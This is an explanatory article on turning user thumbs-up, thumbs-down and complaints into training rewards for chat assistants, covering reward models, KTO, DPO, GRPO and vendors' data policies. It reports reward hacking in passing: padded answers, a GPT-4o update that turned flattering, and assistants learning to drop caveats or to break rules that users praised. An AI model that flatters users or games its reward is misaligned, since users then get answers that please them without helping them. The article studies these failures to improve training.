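# Using user feedback as a training signal for conversational assistants

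## What is user feedback, and how does it reach the training of an assistant?

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show two buttons under each answer, one for approval and one for disapproval. User feedback consists of clicks on these buttons, along with complaints and other reactions from people using an assistant for their own purposes. Companies that build assistants use this feedback to find faults and compare versions of a model. Some also turn it into a reward used to train the next version.

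Suppose someone asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it into her sheet and gets an error. She clicks thumbs-down. In Gemini this button is labeled "Bad response", and Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that she can then pick a reason, type a comment and attach the files she had uploaded. The company receives the click along with the surrounding conversation, which a reviewer may read. The click also counts as a failure for that version of the model, and it may be added to a training set as a label showing that the user disliked that answer to her question. The label can affect the assistant only when developers train a new version, and how it does so depends on their training method.

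### How training works

Training starts with pretraining. A neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it in the same way on a much smaller collection of example answers, a stage called fine-tuning. For ChatGPT, humans or existing models write these examples, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

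Good examples are slow to write. It is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, points out. So developers also collect judgements. An annotator, someone whom a company pays to judge answers under written guidelines, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model: a second model that predicts how good people would judge an answer to be. It gives each answer a score r, and in the most common version the scores relate to the annotators' choices like this:

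P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The reward model is fitted by adjusting it until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the preferred answer need not be correct. Lambert notes that it may simply be less wrong than the other.

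In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them without anyone having to read them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A judgement about one spreadsheet can affect replies that no person has rated, because it changes the reward model's predictions for similar answers, which in turn changes how the assistant answers. Mistakes spread the same way. If annotators lean towards longer answers, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and the assistant will learn to pad. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure.

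User approval is usually one of several rewards used in training. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and says the relative weights of these rewards shape the model's final behaviour. In April 2025 it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, but withdrew the update within days because the model's answers had become too flattering.

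### Users and annotators

Annotators work under contract. Lambert describes how a developer and a data vendor agree on long instruction documents, full of corner cases and priorities, and the vendor then delivers judgements in weekly batches. A typical contract runs for six weeks, and one worth about $500,000 is considered small. Annotators see what the developer has chosen to show them, commonly a conversation and two candidate answers side by side, whereas users mostly see one answer. Users also have read no guidelines, are not paid for their opinions and have their own problems to solve.

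Because of that last point, the woman with the spreadsheet knows things an annotator doesn't. She knows that the formula failed, while an annotator reading the same transcript sees a plausible formula and has no spreadsheet to test it on. She also knows what she meant by her question and whether the answer was pitched at her level. But if the formula had returned a believable wrong total, she might well have clicked thumbs-up, since people often ask because they don't know the answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which compared ChatGPT with an interface built to draw out better feedback, found that verifiability is one of four barriers to useful feedback from users, along with common ground, communication and informativeness. An annotator with time and reference works can catch the wrong total, and guidelines can tell annotators to mark down answers that please and mislead.

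Lambert passes on a question inspired by the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who judges the answers should be the same person who wrote the prompt, since people may reward answers that agree with them. A developer can assign the two roles to different annotators, but users always judge answers to their own prompts.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much users' complaints help models correct their answers. The researchers collected complaints from real conversations and had a language model sort them. The model classified 47.9% as relevant to every future user with the same question. Many of the others were personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then adding that it should be vegan. The researchers then took 1,000 cases with generally relevant complaints and had two models revise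 the faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, went from 26% to 53%.

Part of that gain is nearly automatic, because a revision counted as a success if it dealt with the complaint. The language model that judged this also agreed poorly with human checkers on these real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a cleaner test, the researchers planted 2,000 known errors in good answers. Kappa was 0.81, and telling the models about the error raised the rate of repair from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. A model wrote the complaints in that test, though, so it measures how much an accurate complaint helps, not how often users make one.

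Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with the user's complaint had fixed the issue, and asked a strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare both revisions. It chose the repaired answer in 34% of cases for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. The weak agreement with human checkers applies here too, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, users had identified faults that a capable model often missed when it didn't have their complaints.

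Users also have the advantage of rating the model currently in service. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and annotators' judgements of last year's model become outdated.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement of an answer, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating, a reason tag or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a developer infers a judgement, such as copying the answer, rephrasing the question or leaving. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mentions thumbs, the sentiment of the next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether she returns the next day. Its experiments used a heart emoji that users could attach to a reply. Hearts were scarce, but there were enough to train on, they correlated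 with longer-term satisfaction, and their meaning was unambiguous.

Explicit feedback is clear but scarce, because few users rate responses. Implicit feedback is available from nearly every conversation but is harder to interpret. For example, a user who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or may have given up, and a user may copy a formula before discovering that it doesn't work.

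One way to handle ambiguous reactions is to discard them. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model first classifies whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, hedging, moving on without comment, and thanks for the effort rather than the outcome don't count. Only a clear verdict gets a score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. Discarding the other reactions may sacrifice the large quantity of data that was most of implicit feedback's appeal.

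Users' messages in a conversation can give feedback deliberately or only imply it. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds tests of coding ability from real dialogues, counts a user's direct correction of the code as negative feedback, along with a request for clarification that suggests the previous answer failed. The correction is a deliberate judgement, but the failure is only inferred from the request for clarification, sometimes wrongly, since people also ask for clarification of good answers to hard questions.

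### Three uses of a rating

When a company says it "uses feedback to improve the model", it could mean any of several things, and much confusion about user feedback comes from treating them as the same thing.

A developer may have people review user feedback to look for faults in the assistant. Google has specially trained teams review feedback on Gemini to identify and address the problems users raise. A single thumbs-down can be enough to reveal a fault. If a reviewer opens a conversation about a spreadsheet and finds that the assistant's formula contains a function that does not exist, it hardly matters whether the user who complained was typical or harsh.

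A company may also use ratings to decide whether to release a version. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns, and it keeps monitoring user feedback after the release. In these tests, totals matter much more than any single click. Random assignment also limits the effect of harsh raters by spreading them evenly across both versions.

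Faults in user ratings matter much more when the ratings serve as a reward than when they are used in an A/B test. An A/B test informs one choice between two finished models, whereas reinforcement learning makes many small adjustments, each towards a higher score, so behaviours that raise the score without helping the user tend to accumulate. A slight preference for confident wording could have no effect on a release decision but, after enough training, produce an assistant that never admits doubt. If a company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the release test can miss these faults because it has the same biases as the training.

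Lambert writes that some applications train directly on preferences from everyday use, while others use them only to evaluate models. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the feedback from a given button is used for training or evaluation.

### What a click permits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users of their consumer products keep conversations out of training, but all three make an exception when a user rates a response.

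Training is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* shows where to turn it off. If a user who has turned it off later rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around that answer, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It is less clear how long OpenAI keeps the rating, because its *US privacy policy* (version of September 10, 2026) classes submitting feedback as usage data and sets no separate retention period for it. For chats in general, OpenAI says in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* that it will delete them within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has already removed identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account, or must keep the chat for security or legal reasons.

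Anthropic is more specific. When a user rates one of Claude's answers with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic receives the entire related conversation, including any custom styles and preferences, and stores it for up to five years (*Is my data used for model training?*). Staff see the conversation without the user's ID, and Anthropic does not combine it with the user's other conversations. If the user deletes a conversation without rating it, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*). Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 8, 2025, state that the company "will use", not just "may" use, material on which the user gives feedback for training, even after an opt-out. Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but a rating lets it train on the rated conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan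 can remove the rating buttons for the whole organisation (*Is my data used for model training?*, commercial edition).

Google can receive the most data from a feedback click. When a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity", Google holds her chats for 72 hours and does not use them to improve its models. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, updated on October 26, 2026, if she then submits feedback, she also sends the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Reviewers read this material. Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from her account, and may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Anthropic leaves out raw data from connected services unless the user has copied it into the chat.

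Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button rates the answer and also shares the conversation with the developer. Someone who has just discussed a biopsy or her employer's accounts has a good reason not to rate the answer, however bad it was, so developers probably get less feedback on such conversations than on ones about recipes.

### Before the thumb

Researchers trained chatbots on people's reactions years before these products existed. Early experiments in question answering used verbal cues such as "Yes, that's right!", and a 2017 entry for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, based part of its reward on users' sentiment. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues had a small-talk chatbot ask users for corrections. After each message, the chatbot estimated how satisfied the user was. If the estimate was high, the user's message became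 a new example to imitate. If it was low, the chatbot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the user's answer, which it was then trained to predict.

The new examples made the chatbot better at picking the right reply out of 20 candidates. When trained on 20,000 examples from conversations between humans, it chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 corrections and 60,000 messages from satisfied partners raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples to start from, the gain shrank to 1.6 points. Corrections were more useful per example, since 20,000 of them helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied partners. Hancock and colleagues also found that people's reactions revealed the chatbot's mistakes much better than its own uncertainty did. However, their "users" were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, which makes them closer to annotators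 than to people who need help with a real task.

Today's assistants have hundreds of millions of real users but ask them for much less than the 2019 chatbot did, which asked users what its answer should have been. The comment box is now optional, and when a user leaves only a thumbs-down, the developer receives just the conversation with one reply marked as bad.

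## How does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down become a reward?

Standard reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-down applies to only one answer and doesn't show what a better one would look like. To get a reward from these ratings, developers need either a training method that accepts single ratings or a way to turn them into pairs.

### What a pair provides

To fit a reward model, developers choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse, and adjust the model to make the loss small. Let σ(z) stand for 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as in the formula for annotators' choices. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the usual loss is

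loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss used to train the reward model is named after Bradley and Terry, who published the underlying model of paired comparisons in 1952. The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred answer two points below, so training changes the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

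Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes whatever the two answers have in common. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the assistant that ideal training would produce. A pairwise reward model can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but a poem that gets 3 points isn't necessarily better than a tax answer that gets 1. This is usually harmless and can even help, because a hard prompt lowers both answers' rewards alike and the subtraction removes that effect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so there is no second reward to subtract.

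### Predicting the thumb

The simplest method is to predict the click. The reward model reads the conversation and the answer and produces a score r, and σ(r) is its estimate of the probability of a thumbs-up. With t = 1 for a thumbs-up and t = 0 for a thumbs-down, the loss is

loss = −[t log σ(r) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(r))]

This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for yes-or-no predictions. A model that predicts a 90% chance of approval has a loss of 0.11 if the user approves and 2.30 if she doesn't. The score r is the log-odds of approval, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a thumbs-up to that of a thumbs-down. It can serve directly as the reward.

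*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, measures how much accuracy is lost by training on single labelled answers instead of pairs. The researchers took a public dataset of annotators' pairs, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining answer 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. They trained a classifier on these labels and tested how often it picked the better of two answers to new prompts. Its accuracy was 3% lower than that of a reward model trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

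The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than deployment. The answer kept for each prompt was chosen at random, so every prompt was equally likely to carry a 1 or a 0, whereas with real users, hard prompts collect more than their share of zeros. Real ratings also raise a problem of credit assignment, as the Meta researchers acknowledge. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a long conversation may refer to the last answer, an earlier one, or the whole conversation.

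Rare labels need separate treatment. The Meta team's positive label was the heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of answers, and every answer without one counted as a negative. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be right about 99.9% of the time, so the researchers oversampled the hearts until they made up 10% of a million training examples.

Oversampling makes the predicted probabilities far too high. To correct them, convert each to odds (the probability of a heart divided by the probability of none) and rescale by the ratio between the real odds and the odds in the training set:

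true odds = predicted odds × (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ predicted odds / 111

A prediction of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so the true odds are 1 to 111 and the true probability is about 0.9%. A prediction of 0.9 corresponds to about 7.5%. The correction subtracts 4.7 from every score on the log-odds scale, so it doesn't change how answers rank. The Meta team evaluated its classifier by the probability that a randomly chosen answer with a heart scores above a randomly chosen answer without one. This measure depends only on ranking, so the share of positives doesn't affect it. A developer who only wants to rank answers can skip the correction, but it is needed to forecast how many hearts a new model will get or to add the predicted probability to another reward.

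### Graded ratings

Some feedback comes in grades, such as one to five stars. Reducing the grades to good and bad discards information, while fitting the number directly assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. Ordinal regression avoids both by asking a yes-or-no question at each boundary: is the rating above 1, is it above 2, and so on. With K levels, the loss adds up K − 1 cross-entropy terms:

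loss = −Σ [I(y > k) log P(y > k) + (1 − I(y > k)) log(1 − P(y > k))], for k = 1 to K − 1

Here y is the user's rating, P(y > k) is the predicted probability that it exceeds k, and I(y > k) is 1 if it really does and 0 otherwise. The reward is then the expected rating:

R = 1 + Σ P(y > k)

Suppose there are four levels and the model puts the probability of a rating above 1, 2 and 3 at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. This equals the average of the four levels weighted by their probabilities, which are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss and reward for four grades of satisfaction inferred from users' next messages.

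However, the reward formula in the last line assumes equal steps again. The loss uses only the order of the levels, but the formula gives one point for each boundary. If an outright rejection is much worse than a mild complaint, a developer would have to give the first boundary more weight, and couldn't work out how much from the ratings alone.

### Training without a reward model

It is also possible to train the assistant on the ratings directly. The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 for training on pairs. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the assistant, the reference model, and treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

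g(x, y) = log(probability of y under the model in training / probability of y under the reference model)

If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before, g is log 20, or about 3. DPO multiplies g by a constant and uses the result in place of the reward model's score in the pairwise loss, so it still needs two answers to each prompt.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, replaces the second answer with a reference point z₀. Its loss is the average of λ − v over all rated answers, where

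v = λ₊ σ(β(g − z₀)) if the answer was good

v = λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − g)) if the answer was bad

and λ is whichever of λ₊ and λ₋ applies. Making the loss small means raising g above z₀ for good answers and pushing it below z₀ for bad ones.

The reference point z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved. It is the average of g over the answers that the model would now write to the prompt, which is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose β is 0.1, both λs are 1, and a good answer has g = 3. If z₀ is 1, v is σ(0.2) = 0.55. But if a crude change raised g by 3 for the model's answers in general, z₀ is also 3 and v is 0.5, no higher than before training. To raise v, the model has to learn what was specifically good about the answer. Computing z₀ exactly would require the model to write many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with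 the answer to a different prompt, average g over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero.

The constant β sets how quickly v levels off as g moves away from z₀. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for an imbalance between the numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the good answers together carry 1 to 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones, so with ten bad answers for every good one, λ₋ would be 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. Where avoiding harm matters more than producing excellent answers, they suggest giving the bad ones more total weight than the good ones.

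The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The theory came from experiments with monetary gambles, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently. So if the method works, the reason may have little to do with psychology. The flatness of σ at both ends clearly matters, because it means that answers whose g is already very far from z₀ hardly affect training. This is useful when a user has clicked the wrong button, but it also means that a correct complaint may have little effect if the fault is hard to train away.

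### How well unpaired training works

In the original KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a public set of rated conversations. The KTO version used only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. Its answers beat a set of reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for a version trained with DPO on full pairs. The margins of error, about 3.6 points, overlap, which suggests that KTO lost nothing by training without pairs. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and KTO still outperformed DPO. However, the good and bad labels came from converted preference data, not from people clicking thumbs in a product.

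Later comparisons of KTO and DPO are mixed. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) used the same data with a different model, tried a range of values for β, and found KTO clearly ahead of DPO. In one of its runs, however, the average length of KTO's answers grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, while the win rate dropped by 6.64%. Longer and worse answers are a familiar symptom of reward hacking, although KTO doesn't use a reward model.

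Guo and colleagues also tested a much greater imbalance than the original experiments had. When they kept 1% of the bad answers and all the good ones, KTO reached a win rate of 48.33%. When they kept 1% of the good answers and all the bad ones, the win rate was 22.56%, and the model produced repeated and meaningless text. Bad answers evidently don't teach a model what to write instead. Users' reactions are imbalanced in this same, more harmful direction. In the conversations that Peng and colleagues sampled, 17% of follow-up messages were negative and 1% positive. That ratio lies between 10 to 1, where KTO still worked, and 100 to 1, where it failed.

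Two papers also criticize KTO's reference point, z₀. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), on safety training for Singlish, reports unstable rewards and gradients under KTO, suggests that z₀ may be the cause, and proposes a corrected version. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) modifies the loss to reduce the bias from estimating a reference point batch by batch. Researchers still build on the method. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that do not write strictly from left to right, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to code.

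Jung and colleagues offer an alternative that is closer to the classifier. They use the cross-entropy loss but replace the reward model's score with β times g. They prove that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same data, so lowering it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is rather loose at first. To tighten it, they subtract from every implied reward the midpoint between the average for thumbs-up answers and the average for thumbs-down answers. In their tests, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO, and the shifted version roughly matched it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO's loss also reduces to something like cross-entropy for a simple yes-or-no classifier.

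A separate reward model still has a practical advantage, because it can predict what users would think of answers they haven't rated. A log of thumbs covers only answers that some earlier model wrote. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared training on a fixed set of answers with training on answers that the model writes as it learns. The fresh answers led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, whether the training method was DPO, KTO or a reinforcement learning method. *Humanline* also closed the gap with fixed data, by regularly updating the reference model and limiting how much any one word's change in probability could count, but only when the answers were reasonably probable under the reference model to begin with. A reward model supplied the labels in both cases, so the experiment did not test how well this method works with users' noisier judgements.

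Results from real conversations are also mixed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, extracted hundreds of thousands of user reactions from over a million chats and used them to train models that outperformed their baselines. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, built on that work and found that promoting the answers users liked and suppressing the ones they disliked can make a model worse. One likely reason is that a reaction depends on the prompt as well as the answer.

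### Hard prompts and bad ratings

Jung and colleagues' guarantee fails on real feedback because the proof assumes that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the same prompts. In their example, an assistant is good at writing and poor at coding, so its thumbs-up ratings come mostly from people who wanted a letter or a speech, and its thumbs-down ratings from people whose programs would not run. The prompts can also differ when the assistant is not at fault. Someone who asks for a cure for tinnitus is likely to be disappointed by an honest answer, while a user who wants a birthday rhyme will be happy with almost any rhyme.

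A rough way to write this down is to split the log-odds of approval into two parts:

log-odds of a thumbs-up = a(x) + q(x, y)

The first part, a(x), is how easy it is to please people when answering the prompt, and the second, q(x, y), is how good this answer is compared with other answers to the same prompt. Only q is useful for training the assistant to answer better. The a(x) term cancels out in the pairwise loss, but a classifier trained on single ratings predicts the sum, and it can reach fairly high accuracy by recognising easy prompts while learning very little about answers. Accuracy at predicting thumbs across all conversations is therefore a poor test of a reward model.

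KTO has no separate score for prompts, and it has a different problem. A model's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt must add up to one. If users dislike whatever the model writes about tinnitus, KTO lowers the probability of those answers, which raises the probability of others, perhaps worse ones that nobody has rated yet.

Ratings also reflect properties of the prompt other than its difficulty. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts which drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one of their two collections, these prompts were also of the lowest quality, and many were attempts to get the model to break its rules, which users praised it for doing. A classifier trained on that praise learns what those users like, which is not what a developer would want to reinforce.

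Jung and colleagues correct for the mismatch by weighting the thumbs-downs. They train a small model to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that a rating is a thumbs-up, and multiply the loss of each thumbs-down by that probability divided by the estimated probability of a thumbs-down. Suppose 100 thumbs-ups consist of 80 for writing and 20 for coding, and 100 thumbs-downs consist of 20 for writing and 80 for coding. Each thumbs-down for writing then gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each thumbs-down for coding gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The weighted thumbs-downs total 80 for writing and 20 for coding, the same mix as the thumbs-ups.

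They report robust results with two base models and three datasets, although they made the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels by converting existing helpfulness scores. The example also shows two drawbacks of the weighting. Twenty complaints about writing now carry as much weight as eighty, so a few odd ones can have a large effect. Complaints about coding, where the assistant most needs to improve, count the least.

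### Getting pairs from users

A developer can also turn the ratings into pairs. When several people have rated different answers to the same prompt, Lambert describes pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Users seldom type exactly the same prompt, but many ask nearly the same thing, so a developer can pair answers to similar prompts instead. For example, two users may ask how to convert text into dates in a spreadsheet, and only one may approve of the answer. Pairing the two answers removes most of the effect of the prompt's difficulty on the ratings, provided that the questions really are alike. If the second user's dates were in three different formats, that task was harder, and the difference in difficulty would be mislabeled as a difference in quality. Stricter matching reduces this error but leaves fewer pairs. The two users may also differ in how generously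 they rate.

Showing a user two answers and asking which she prefers avoids having to match answers into pairs. ChatGPT has done this, and Arena, a public site for comparing models, does it too but also lets people declare a tie. Each choice can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. But the company has to generate two answers, and the user has to read both when she only wanted one. Lambert reproduces two answers ChatGPT asked him to choose between, which were very close in content, and a forced choice between near-identical answers is mostly noise.

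Because such choices are scarce, it makes sense to use them to label other answers too. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) train on a small number of pairs and a large pool of unpaired answers. They look for a reward threshold that separates winning answers from losing ones, and use it to label the pool. When the prompts are mixed, a decent answer to a hard prompt may fall below the threshold and be labelled as losing.

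Once a reward model exists, it can be used to create more preference pairs. Peng and colleagues had an assistant write several answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model built from user reactions, and used the best and worst as a pair for DPO training. The assistant's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 when it wrote all its answers before training began, and to 62.6 when it wrote new ones during training.

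### Comparing answers during training

Many reinforcement learning methods compare answers in a similar way. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the assistant writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. Suppose that four answers to a hard prompt score −2, −1, −1 and 0, and four answers to an easy prompt score 3, 4, 4 and 5. Both groups have the advantages −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The easy prompt's five extra points don't affect the advantages, so a(x) does no damage in this example, though it may in other cases.

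That holds only if the reward model has separated a(x) from its score for the answer. Answers to hard prompts look different from answers to easy ones, and the reward model can learn to penalise the difference. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers about writing and 40% of answers about medicine, whether or not the answers include caveats such as advice to see a doctor. Caveats appear in 10% of the writing answers and 70% of the medical ones. If there are as many writing answers as medical ones, users approve of 45% of the answers with caveats and 70% of those without.

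A reward model that takes full account of the prompt could attribute the whole gap to the topic. One that relies partly on the caveat, which is easy to detect, will give answers with caveats lower scores. If the assistant then writes four answers to a medical question, subtracting the group's average score removes the penalty for medicine, because all four answers share the same prompt. The penalty for caveats remains on the answers that contain them. The answer without a caveat therefore scores highest, and the assistant learns to leave caveats out. Comparing answers within the group can't correct this error, because it is already in their scores.

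Developers have to correct this problem earlier, when they fit the reward model. They can weight the prompts, or they can subtract from each rating the average rating for its prompt, so that the reward model only has to predict how answers to the same prompt differ in rating. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's pairwise data can be rewritten in this form, as answer scores that average zero, and they centre single ratings in the same way. When a prompt has only one rating, that rating equals the average and the difference is always zero, so a developer would have to estimate the average from similar prompts.

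### Combining the user reward with others

The common way to combine user approval with the other rewards used in training is a weighted sum, for example

R = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval

usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. Meta's researchers used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for user approval. They gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the weights divided up the training effort instead of adding three scores for the same answer. As the weight on approval rose, the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 and then to 1.28. The share of unsafe answers on the safety prompts went from 11.4% without the approval reward to 12.8% and 12.7% with it.

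When a developer adds scores together, the effect of each weight depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. Correcting for oversampling can change that scale. If the approval reward is a probability, it might range from 10% to 90% across answers before the correction and from 0.1% to 7.5% after it, when a weight of 0.3 has almost no effect. If the reward is in log-odds, the correction shifts every answer's score by the same amount, so it cannot change which answer scores highest.

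Weighted sums also allow any loss of quality if the gain in approval is large enough. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for approval, while answer B scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A gets 0.72 and B gets 0.76, so training favours the less helpful answer. The developer can prevent this with a constraint that sets a minimum for helpfulness, say 0.8, and rewards approval only among answers that reach it. A then wins however much users like B. After their most heavily optimised model began saying goodbye to users for no reason, the Meta researchers suggested a constraint of this kind for future work, but they did not test one.

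Meta trained its helpfulness model with a pairwise loss, which stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores for a given prompt. A constraint that sets a fixed minimum score could therefore be hard to meet for one prompt and trivial for the next. A developer could instead require each answer to score at least as well as the reference model's answer to the same prompt, since the constant cancels when the two scores are compared.

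## What does the reason behind a complaint add?

The methods described so far respond to every thumbs-down by lowering the score of the whole answer, whatever the user disliked about it. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her landlord can keep her deposit, then clicks thumbs-down on the answer. The assistant may have got a legal deadline wrong. It may have written eight paragraphs when she wanted two, refused to discuss legal questions, or explained the law when she had asked for a letter to the landlord. Or it may have correctly told her that the landlord can keep the money, which she didn't want to hear. A developer who knows which of these happened can do something more useful than lower the answer's score.

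### A different response to each reason

Someone can check a complaint about the deadline. If the deadline is wrong, the negative label is correct, but a corrected answer would teach the model more than the label alone. If the deadline is right, the label would train the model to avoid a true statement.

A user who complains that an answer is too long isn't necessarily disputing its facts, but a bare negative label penalises them along with the padding. A better training example pairs the original answer with a shorter version that has the same content. Other users may not want the shorter version, though. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 users of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In these summaries, 36.0% of users preferred concise answers and 49.9% preferred expansive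 ones. Developers therefore need to weigh complaints about length against complaints about missing detail, preferably on similar questions, before they shorten answers for everyone.

If the assistant refused, a reviewer should compare the request with the developer's refusal policy. The tenant's complaint is valid if the policy allows general legal information. If she had asked for help forging the landlord's signature, the assistant would have been right to refuse, and her complaint should not count against it.

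A complaint that the assistant ignored an instruction is easier to verify, because the instruction is in the conversation. The tenant asked for a letter and got an explanation, so the remedy is to write the letter and train the model to prefer it to the explanation.

The correct but unwelcome answer should stay out of the training data, because the tenant's disappointment doesn't show how to answer better, and training on it would penalize the assistant for being honest.

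### Asking users for the reason

Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a guide for designers of web applications, recommends following a thumbs-down with a dialogue box that contains a list of reasons and an optional text field. The list can accept several reasons or only one. If it accepts only one, a user who gets an answer that is both false and too long can select only the fault they minded more.

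Some lists are much more detailed than others. Oracle gives chatbot users four choices: "Inaccurate", "Inappropriate", "Irrelevant" and "Other". HighLevel's *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, which covers an assistant in marketing software, lists eight, including ignored instructions, missing context, the wrong tone and a refusal when the assistant should have helped. The security company Sophos lets users attach several tags to one rating and also offers tags for praise, such as "Uses analyst-friendly language" (Sophos' *Give feedback*).

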